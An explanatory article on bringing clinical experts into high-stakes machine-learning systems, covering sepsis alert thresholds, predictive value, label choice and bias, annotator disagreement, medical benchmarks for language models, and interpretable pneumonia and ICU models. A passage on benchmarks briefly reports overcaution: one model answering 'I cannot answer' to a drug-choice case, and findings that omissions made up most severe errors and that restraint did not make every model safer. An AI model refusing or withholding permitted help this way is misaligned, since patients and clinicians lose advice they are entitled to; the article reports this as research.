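# Integrating domain expert knowledge into high-stakes machine learning systems

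## What makes a machine-learning output high-stakes

In machine learning, developers don't write out rules but run a procedure that finds patterns in past records and produces a model. The model takes in facts about a new case and returns an output, often a probability. Some outputs go to people whose mistakes can kill. For example, a nurse may get a warning that a patient might have sepsis, and in a trial in Copenhagen, emergency dispatchers got alerts that a caller might be describing a cardiac arrest. Software that informs or advises the person making a decision is called decision support. People with training and experience in the field where the decision falls, like the nurse and the dispatchers, are domain experts. Their knowledge can enter the system at many points, from the choice of what the model predicts to how someone responds to an alarm.

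A decision is high-stakes if an error can do serious harm that is hard to reverse. Most machine-learning outputs inform lower-stakes decisions.

### A film recommendation and a sepsis warning

A streaming service's model that estimates how likely a viewer is to enjoy a film can be nearly the same mathematically as a hospital's model that estimates how likely a patient is to have sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, cite an estimate of more than ten million sepsis deaths a year.

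A viewer who gets a bad film recommendation loses twenty minutes and picks another film, but a patient whose sepsis is missed can die, and there is little time to correct the mistake. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend antibiotics, ideally within an hour, when sepsis is probable or the patient may be in septic shock, the form with dangerously low blood pressure. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest a quick investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists.

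The evidence for those time limits is weaker than their precision suggests. The panel's lead author, Hallie Prescott, told CHEST Physician that patients do better with faster treatment, "period", but the panel rates the certainty of the evidence behind both limits as very low. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, Hsieh, Chiu and colleagues (2026) retrospectively studied 15,317 patients at one Taiwanese hospital. Of those who got antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of the rest. But the later group was also sicker (56% had septic shock, compared with 46%), and after adjusting for such differences, the early group's hazard of death was only about 6% lower. Delay probably does harm, but nobody has established how much. False alarms also do some harm, because broad-spectrum antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and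 promote antibiotic resistance, and the staff who respond leave other patients waiting.

The streaming service soon finds out how well its recommendations worked. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which describes an experiment at Netflix, measures the match between viewer and title by whether people watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes and whether they gave a thumbs up. Some goals take longer to check, but the service still learns the result. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), the aim is to recommend podcasts that listeners return to over two months.

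Doctors may never learn whether a sepsis diagnosis was correct. A patient who recovers after antibiotics may have had sepsis that the drugs cured, or may not have had it at all, and no later test can show which. For *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent intensive-care doctors five written cases, each covering the whole hospital course, and asked for a diagnosis. Agreement among the 94 who replied was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the one case designed to be obvious, it fell to 0.11. Only about one in six of the doctors contacted took part, mostly from academic hospitals, so the exact figure may not apply to other doctors. But the respondents were specialists in the condition, and most felt confident in the definitions.

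The two cases also differ in how common the predicted outcome is. Viewers often find films they like, but most patients on an ordinary ward do not have sepsis, which greatly lowers the share of warnings that are correct. The viewer bears the loss from a bad film and is also the best judge of it, whereas the patient bears the loss from a missed infection and usually has no means of judging the warning. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) use the term "epistemic dependence" for relying on expertise that one cannot check. The nurse can at least examine the patient, but cannot tell from a score alone whether it is reliable.

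### The same algorithm in a different job

Whether an output is high-stakes depends on how it is used, not on the algorithm that produces it. Sokol and colleagues describe artificial intelligence as a technology that is "agnostic of its application". A hospital could use the same sepsis model to page a nurse or to estimate how much of an antibiotic to order for the next quarter. In the second use, errors on individual patients partly cancel out, and no patient's treatment depends on any one prediction. Much hospital software is low-stakes in this way, such as software that forecasts how many meals the kitchen should cook or how many people will miss their appointments. But a new use can raise the stakes. If a clinic starts double-booking the patients whom the model marks as likely no-shows, a wrong prediction can mean that a sick person waits.

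Recommender systems can also do harm. Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and found that this was a substantial factor in harm to a young user. The case centred on autoplay and endless feeds, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*, so the verdict covered more than recommendation. Both companies said they would appeal. The plaintiff had started using YouTube at six. Harm that builds up over years in a child is slow to show and hard to undo, so the stakes are much closer to those of the sepsis warning than to those of recommending one dull film.

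### The basic measurements

Developers build a sepsis model from training data, which here means the records of past patients, including their heart rates and blood tests. Each record has a label, the answer the model has to predict, which in this case is whether the patient had sepsis. Somebody had to decide that answer, so the kind of disagreement that Rhee and colleagues found can end up in the labels.

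Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag. Flagging patients at lower scores raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The base rate is the share of all patients who have sepsis. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, one can treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for most purposes when the base rate changes, though in practice they can drift.

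Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk of sepsis turn out to have it. Calibration is necessary but limited. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a model assigning every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat.

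Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the training data and the cases the model is now used on. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) mentions a hospital that changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, while introducing a system that warns when patients are deteriorating. The new readings did not match the scale the model was built for.

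When only the base rate differs between training and use, arithmetic can correct the model's probabilities. Developers often train medical models on a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than hospitals see. Suppose half the training patients had sepsis and the model gives a new patient a 90% probability of sepsis, or odds of 9 to 1. On a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Elkan (2001) proved the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The rule assumes that sick patients resemble the sick patients in the training data and healthy patients resemble the healthy ones, which would no longer hold if the hospital adopted a new troponin test.

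### Where to set the alarm

A probability is not yet a decision. Say the model gives a patient a probability p of having sepsis. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative), and treat correct decisions as free. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alert is the better choice when

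(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN). Dividing by the bracket gives the decision threshold, the probability above which the system should raise an alert:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for acting depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. So it can be right to act as if a patient has sepsis when the patient almost certainly does not. Elkan, who derived the rule for machine learning, gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

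Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gave doctors a version of this two decades earlier. It sets two thresholds for the probability of disease, because a doctor can also order another test. Below the lower threshold the doctor withholds treatment, above the higher one the doctor treats without waiting for the test, and in between the doctor tests. The sepsis guidelines follow roughly the same pattern. They advise doctors to hold off and watch if infection is unlikely, investigate quickly if sepsis is possible, and treat at once if it is probable.

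Correct decisions are not really free, since treatment has side effects even for people who need it. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) includes those costs in a threshold for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke:

p* = (C_FP − C_TN) / ((C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP))

Here C_TP and C_TN are the costs of correctly alerting and correctly not alerting. As the assumed probability of a stroke after a miss rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the threshold falls from 38% to 22%, even though the detector is unchanged.

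People have to judge how bad each kind of error is. One way to infer their judgments is to start with the risk at which they would act and work backwards through the formula. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* does this for a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

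The threshold also depends on the model's calibration, at least near the decision point. If a model predicts a 2% risk for patients whose actual risk is 10%, it will miss patients whom the formula would have flagged at their actual risk. One remedy is to skip the formula and choose the cut-off that results in the least total harm from errors on a sample of local cases reviewed by experts. This works as long as the model still ranks patients usefully and the relation between scores and outcomes stays stable.

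### How many of the alerts are right

The nurse who gets an alert wants to know the chance that this patient has sepsis. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

In a hypothetical hospital, 1% of 10,000 patients have sepsis, and a model detects it with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The model flags 90 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 495 of the 9,900 without it. Of its 585 alerts, 90, or about 15%, are correct. If 10% of the patients had sepsis, two thirds of the same model's alerts would be correct.

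Clinicians tend to get this wrong. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier experiments in which they often confused predictive value with sensitivity, and reached the correct answer only about 10% of the time when the problem was stated in percentages. According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, counting patients, as above, makes the problem easier. In its example of a mammogram with 90% sensitivity, a 9% false-positive rate and a 1% base rate, about 9% of the women with a positive result have cancer.

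A model whose alerts are wrong 85% of the time can still be worth using if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50, the hypothetical model's 495 false alarms and 10 misses add up to 995. Never alerting would total 5,000, and alerting for every patient would total 9,900. The model is therefore well worth having, even though it is right for only 95% of patients and never alerting would be right for 99%. Accuracy gives the wrong ranking here because, as Flores and colleagues note, it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The calculation also assumes that nurses answer the 500th alert as carefully as the first, which they may not do after five or six false alarms for every real one.

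### Why involve an expert

There are four main reasons to keep an expert in such a decision. None guarantees that a given expert improves on a given model, which only a direct comparison can show. Some of the reasons also weaken more than others as models get better.

A model can lack relevant information because nobody recorded it. Reinmund and colleagues spent over 100 hours observing an English organisation that was introducing a model to prevent falls among older people, and reviewed 22 studies of similar tools in use. One recurring problem was "hidden predictors", such as visual cues that staff rely on but the tool never receives. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients, one getting worse and one recovering, whose readings are the same at one moment. A model given only those readings makes the same prediction for both.

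The gap also appears with language models, the software behind chatbots. *UtilityBench* (2026) includes a test case in which the model must choose which of four drugs suits a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands, without being given a diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol returned "Propranolol"; Gemini 3.6 Flash returned "I cannot answer". A doctor in the room could examine her. Better models can partly close this gap. One that takes in the whole series of readings can separate Sokol's two patients, and one that asks questions could find out more about the tremor. But a more capable model with the same inputs will not recover a fact that nobody measured or typed in.

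Experts can help with cases unlike those a model was trained on, although some cases are unfamiliar to experts too. An expert who hears that the laboratory has changed its troponin test can discount the readings, and one who meets a strange combination of symptoms can reason from how the body works. Of the reasons to involve experts, this one is probably weakening fastest, because models trained on far more varied material meet fewer cases that are new to them. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models 576 written cases and asked for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. For a randomly chosen emergency and non-emergency, the models they plotted gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. The test had only 64 emergencies, or four scenarios at 16 variants each, but the figure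 was still 88% to 94% on a larger set with many more borderline cases.

**Trade-offs between values.** Two doctors can agree on the probability of an emergency but disagree about whether to send the patient to emergency care, because they weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip differently. Yamin and colleagues argue that no weighting is right everywhere, since different ones may be reasonable for a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic. A model's decisions reflect some weighting even if nobody chose it. In an earlier test on the same cases, the consumer service ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms on about 10% of the other cases. The other model families that Yamin and colleagues plotted caught 94% to 100% by default, with false alarms on 12% to 28%.

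The researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as making a needless referral. The share of emergencies it sent to hospital then rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. The researchers could not rerun ChatGPT Health itself, and the choice of threshold does not explain all of its misses. Most of the models ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated.

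Greater accuracy reduces this problem but does not remove it. As the probabilities get closer to 0 or 1, fewer patients sit near any plausible threshold, but somebody still has to set the threshold for the rest. An expert need not do this in every case. A hospital can settle the ratio in advance, with patients as well as doctors taking part, and capable models will follow it fairly closely, though not exactly.

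**Accountability.** Patients and courts want a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. Kim and colleagues had 166 participants imagine themselves as the patient while watching a video of a technician performing a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Participants thought less of a technician who made an error, even though the scan always ended successfully, while their trust in the AI that helped correct the error changed comparatively little. These are lay people's reactions to a video, not evidence about legal liability, but they suggest that people still blame the human when software helps correct the error. Better models do not remove this reason for involving an expert, because someone must still answer for any error that occurs. Holding an expert accountable protects the patient only if the expert has the time and information to catch a mistake before acting on it.

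## Putting expert knowledge into labels and models

Other people make most of the decisions behind a model's output before an expert sees it. They choose what the model predicts, label the past cases, and decide which patterns the model may use. Experts can influence all of these decisions. The choice of what to predict comes first, and later checks may do little to repair a bad choice.

### Choosing what to predict

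Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial software to find candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product using a large academic hospital's records on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's health-care costs for the next year. The hospital used that prediction as a measure of medical need. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors got a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

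The software's cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, and Black patients also had worse blood pressure and diabetes at any given score. This is because health systems spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs correctly will underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that obstacles such as transport and work, along with distrust and discrimination, contribute to the lower spending. They also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared.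 In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Changing the label helped, whereas a more accurate algorithm would only have predicted costs more precisely. The researchers trained new models on the same records in the same way, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

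Someone who had run such programmes could have pointed out, before anybody trained a model, that they work mainly by preventing medical crises and that they increase some kinds of spending. Predicting cost was still defensible, because the programme aims partly to save money and cost was the standard label across the industry. Counting flare-ups also has a flaw, because a condition enters the records only if the patient reaches a doctor.

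Doctors could correct the scores but did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have made it 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on things the simulation left out, such as which clinic a patient attended, so the doctors may not be responsible for all of the shortfall.

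### Labels from experts who disagree

A cost is at least a definite number. Many medical labels are judgements, and specialists often disagree about them, as they did about sepsis. Developers therefore tend to ask several experts to label the same cases and measure how well they agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

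κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label.

Suppose two doctors review the same 100 records and each finds sepsis in 20. They agree on 10 patients with sepsis and 70 without, so observed agreement (p_o) is 80%. If both had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on sepsis in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of records and on its absence in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement (p_e) is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each doctor had instead found sepsis in 50 records and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.6. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is.

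For *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* (2026), two experts judged 51 statements that language models had extracted from papers about a type of cancer treatment. At first they agreed on only 55% of them, with a kappa of 0.05, mostly because one was stricter than the other. After they got written criteria, they agreed on 92%. Kappa rose only to 0.29, because nearly all the statements were correct and chance alone would have produced most of that agreement. Kappa therefore understates how much the written criteria helped.

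Labellers' experience can also affect how well they agree. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026), five emergency specialists and five trainees read the same heart tracings for signs of a blocked artery. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.40 among the specialists and 0.09 among the trainees, which is barely above chance. A hospital that saves money by having trainees do the labelling could end up with labels that are mostly noise.

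When experts disagree, a common method is to ask another expert to decide. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (2026) tests software that answers questions about cancer patients' records. The raters agreed directly on 65% of 500 items, and an adjudicator settled another 29%. The researchers excluded the remaining 6% because the raters or the adjudicator had abstained. About three quarters of the adjudicated disagreements were over equivalent answers or clinically unimportant differences, and 8% were clinically significant. Excluding items because experts abstained gives a cleaner test, but it leaves out cases that doctors still see in practice.

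Another method is to take a majority vote, but then neither the labels nor the model's score shows where the experts disagreed. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses bone marrow samples, where trained pathologists can differ over which cells count as plasma cells. A model with 94% accuracy on such labels agrees with the panel 94% of the time, but the panel can be wrong. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the labels are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If so, a finding that a model "matches doctors" means little unless the researchers also report results for the cases where the label is fairly certain.

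Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, tested how disagreement between experts affects models trained on their labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow used six measurements to rate how ill patients were in the same 60 cases, on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.38 on a version of kappa for groups of raters. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from another dataset, half from patients about to leave intensive care alive and half from patients about to die there. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.26. Agreement was lower for the patients who left alive than for those who died.

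Sixty cases is a very small training set, so some of that variation probably comes from the lack of data and not from the consultants. The study is still useful because it compared the models' predictions with what happened to the patients. No single consultant's labels stood out as the ones to use, and models built on the majority vote were consistently worse than the best available models. A majority vote usually worked better when it included only the consultants whose labels a model could learn to reproduce.

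Language models can now propose labels for experts to check. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed the suggested labels for 1,000 chest X-rays, and in 619 cases the majority did not fully agree with them. That figure overstates the errors because it combines "disagree" with "agree mostly", which the radiologists used inconsistently. But it shows that they were not simply approving the suggestions. Because experts might do that, the researchers who had experts judge the 51 statements hid a language model's verdicts from them.

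### Marking schemes for language models

Language models learn most of what they know about medicine from general text rather than a hospital's labelled cases, so much of experts' influence comes through the criteria used to grade the models' answers. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, physicians judged whether a model's answer met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

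Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so the disagreement did not come from a few harsh markers. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the ones in between. When a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high as for questions without any uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers could therefore reduce disagreement slightly by filling in missing facts, but such gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

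Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked experts to rate possible actions instead of whole answers. They started with 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary-care doctors had asked specialists about real patients. A case entered the final set of 100 only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended care. Eight language models then proposed actions a doctor might take for each patient, sensible or not, and the team merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians independently rated each action, producing 12,747 annotations.

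The raters used a nine-point scale that covers both whether an action does more good than harm and how severe the harm could be. They considered harm from actions, such as prescribing a dangerous drug, and from omissions, such as leaving out a critical test. An error counted as severe only if all three raters thought so. For options that they considered appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point band 95.5% of the time. This is a more lenient standard than kappa, and the team had already dropped any case that a specialist objected to.

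The researchers ran 31 language models, nearly all from 2025, on the 100 cases. The best model made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst in about 22%. A strategy of always reassuring the patient and doing nothing else did worse than every model, with a severe error in about 29% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but only about half of all their harmful errors. The test's design explains part of the high share among severe errors, because omissions still made up 64% of them when the researchers picked options at random.

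This suggests that a more cautious model isn't always safer. GPT-5 made few doubtful recommendations by default, and it became safer when the researchers' prompt made it less restrained. Gemini 2.5 Flash made recommendations more freely, and the same change made it less safe. On 30 of the cases, the best model scored about 10 percentage points higher on safety than ten generalist physicians who could search the internet but not use AI. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the error rates are out of date. The ratings are also predictions of harm, made by doctors who mostly know academic hospitals, and nobody followed up what happened to the patients.

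### Building knowledge into the model

Experts can also change what a model learns from its labels, most simply by choosing its inputs. They can drop a variable, combine several into an established clinical index, or replace exact measurements with ranges such as "normal" and "high". Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, tried eight ways of adding medical knowledge to models that predict diabetes, using records on 768 women. Two of these were input changes that made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Dropping skin thickness, which is related to diabetes only through obesity, changed accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, and replacing measurements with clinical ranges in another type of model changed it from 71.2% to 68.8%.

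A prior distribution expresses what experts believe before they see the data, and how firmly they believe it. Suppose they expect a drug to cause a reaction in 2% of patients, and are as confident as if they had already watched 100 patients and seen 2 reactions. A ward then gives the drug to 10 patients and one reacts. The rate in the new data alone is 10%. Adding the experts' imaginary patients gives (2 + 1) / (100 + 10), or 2.7%, which is probably a better estimate. If the ward had instead treated 1,000 patients and 100 had reacted, the combined estimate would be 102 / 1,100, or 9.3%, and the experts' opinion would have little effect.

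The main danger is overconfidence. If the experts had claimed to be as confident as if they had seen 10,000 patients, the estimate after the same 1,000 patients would still be only 2.7%, even though 10% of those patients had reacted.

A monotonic constraint lets experts specify the direction of a relationship without saying how steep it is. For example, they may require that predicted risk never fall as the number of failing organs rises. The training procedure then rejects any pattern that breaks this rule, which helps when there are few patients and the data are noisy. But the constraint does harm if the real relationship changes direction. Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so a model whose predicted risk could only rise with temperature would miss the coldest patients.

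A more flexible method is to add a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = L_data + λ·L_knowledge

L_data measures how badly the model fits the labels, and L_knowledge measures how far it departs from what the experts believe. The experts have no influence when λ is zero and gain influence as it grows, until the data have almost none.

Sirocchi and colleagues took two rules from diabetes guidelines. People with a body mass index of at least 30 and a glucose reading of at least 126 probably have diabetes or will develop it, and people with an index of 25 or less and a reading of 100 or less probably will not. Whenever one of the rules gave the right answer for a patient, the model's error on that patient counted four times instead of once. This amounts to adding a second term with λ = 3:

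L = (1/N) Σ L_i + 3 × (1/N) Σ L_i (over patients whom a rule classifies correctly)

L_i is the error on patient i and N is the number of patients. If a rule was wrong about a patient, that patient still counted as usual, which limited the damage a bad rule could do.

The average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 72.5% to 74.7%, but positive predictive value fell from 69.0% to 63.2%. The model seems to have found more of the women with diabetes but also raised more false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse missing a case is than raising a false alarm, which the penalty does not determine.

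Experts can give a language model their knowledge as ordinary text. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a library of guidelines or reference works for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. Editors can update a guideline without retraining the model, and a doctor can look up the passage. The method fails if the search finds the wrong passage, or if the guideline is out of date or does not cover the patient.

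Wu and colleagues included two commercial medical systems of this kind. One of them, LiSA 1.0, recommended every highly appropriate action in 67% of cases, the best result of any single system. Its rate of severe errors, however, was statistically indistinguishable from those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and other general models. The systems differ in many ways besides retrieval, so this is weak evidence about retrieval itself, but it suggests a good library may help a model leave less out. The best combination the researchers found ran two general models and LiSA 1.0 in sequence, each revising the previous one's advice.

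### The pneumonia model and asthma

These methods don't help much if nobody notices that a model has learned something dangerous. In the best-known example, an American project in the mid-1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. One of the models produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, under one of these rules, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

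The pattern was real because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have deprived them of that treatment.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team still chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but they could not see what else the network had learned. It might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk of death, if pregnant women also got more intensive care.

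By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a model that was both readable and accurate. It was an additive model, which has roughly this form:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each f is a graph that gives the number of points a patient gets for one variable, and the model also includes a few graphs for pairs of variables. If a patient's baseline risk is 10%, one extra point raises it to about 23%. The researchers trained the model on data from the 1990s project, which covered 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees.

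A doctor who looks through the graphs can see that asthma takes points away, and can then set that graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma adds points, without changing the other graphs. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. The old rule-based system had revealed neither pattern. But not all expert input helped. In the 1990s, doctors had carefully divided age and other measurements into ranges, and using those ranges in the additive model lowered its AUC by about 0.01.

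Whether the asthma graph needs correcting depends on what the prediction is for. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that wants to know how many patients will survive so that it can set aside money for their care. Asthma patients will keep getting fast treatment, so the insurer should leave the graph as it is. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to patients without that treatment, and the graph is wrong for this purpose.

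Deciding what the corrected graph should look like is harder. Few asthma patients in the data went without intensive treatment, so the data can't show how many would have died without it. Setting the graph to zero treats asthma as harmless, which is still too optimistic. Requiring that asthma never lower the risk has the same problem, since the model would most likely settle at zero. Deleting asthma from the data doesn't work either, as Caruana warns, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related variables, such as wheezing. A doctor therefore has to estimate the number. Even the doctors' explanation of the pattern was partly a guess. In Caruana's account, they said only that these patients were "probably" admitted at once and probably sought help sooner.

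### Expert-augmented machine learning

Doctors can look through a few dozen graphs, but not the thousands that a model trained on a modern hospital's records may have. They may also overlook a pattern less strange than the one for asthma. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) developed a more systematic way to compare what a model has learned with what clinicians believe. They tested it on 24,508 intensive-care cases from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, with death in hospital as the label.

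1. An algorithm builds many small decision trees and turns the paths through them into rules. A rule might pick out patients who are over 75, have a systolic blood pressure below 80 and score below 10 on a scale of consciousness. A second procedure keeps only the rules that help most with prediction, which in this case left 126.
2. Clinicians rate the rules. Fifteen of them said, on a five-point scale, whether patients who fit each rule had a higher or lower risk of death than the average patient. They did not see the actual death rates. The task took 41 minutes on average, far less than reviewing thousands of patients would have.
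3. The researchers rank the rules twice, by actual death rate and by the clinicians' average rating. The difference between a rule's two positions measures the disagreement.
4. They investigate the rules with the largest disagreements.
5. They build a new model that relies less on the disputed rules, or leaves them out.

The clinicians' ratings mostly followed the death rates, and some of the large disagreements exposed faults in the data. For example, staff cannot properly test the consciousness of a patient with a breathing tube, and the database had given these patients the lowest possible score, which made them look like patients in a deep coma. Their death rate was 19%, compared with 28% among patients without a tube who really had very low scores.

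Another fault involved a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. It was missing for 54% of patients, most of whom had no breathing tube, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average value. Patients with readings just above that average were therefore mostly people with tubes, who were sicker. The clinicians were right that good oxygen readings are a good sign, but the model had learned to use the readings as a proxy for having a tube.

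For the last step, the method adds a penalty of the kind described above. One version is:

λ × Σ (|ΔRank_k| / SD_k) × |c_k|

Here c_k is the weight of rule k in the model, ΔRank_k is the disagreement between the clinicians and the data, and SD_k is the spread of the clinicians' answers. A rule loses more weight if the clinicians disagree with the data, and still more if they also agree with one another.

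Leaving out disputed rules made predictions worse on patients from the same dataset, as expected, because the algorithm had chosen those rules for how well they fitted that dataset. The researchers then tested the models on the same patients after the database's managers had recoded many of the measurements, and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. In both cases, leaving out the most disputed rules improved predictions. Leaving out too many made them worse again, and a model with only the 53 least disputed rules did poorly. Without the most disputed rules, a model needed about 400 patients to reach its best performance, compared with about 800 for a model with all the rules. All of these patients came from one hospital, so the study showed that the method can work despite recoding and the passage of time, but did not test it at a different hospital.

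Two more recent studies have tested the method elsewhere. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict when doctors could safely remove a child's breathing tube. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules. Adding their ratings changed the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814 at the hospital that supplied the training data, and from 0.791 to 0.799 at a second hospital. The pattern is the same as in Boston, but the gain is tiny. It may also be slightly overstated, because 0.799 is the result for the best of several versions. The two hospitals belong to the same health system and use the same brand of records software, so a less similar hospital would be a harder test.

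One rule shows what the clinicians contributed. It covered lightly sedated children who had been on a ventilator for only about 12 hours. In the training data, none of these children had their tubes successfully removed within the model's time window, so the model ranked them last, while the clinicians ranked them near the top. The success rate for such children was 20% among later patients at the same hospital and 40% at the second hospital.

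In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to an intensive care warning system in Guangzhou, using second-by-second readings from 1,702 patients. A statistical procedure cut the initial 3,198 rules to 389, and 180 remained after clinicians reviewed them and the team retrained the model. On local patients, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 0.48 to 0.52 after the statistical cut and to 0.56 after the review. On American patients, the final system scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the random forest it came from at that model's best setting.

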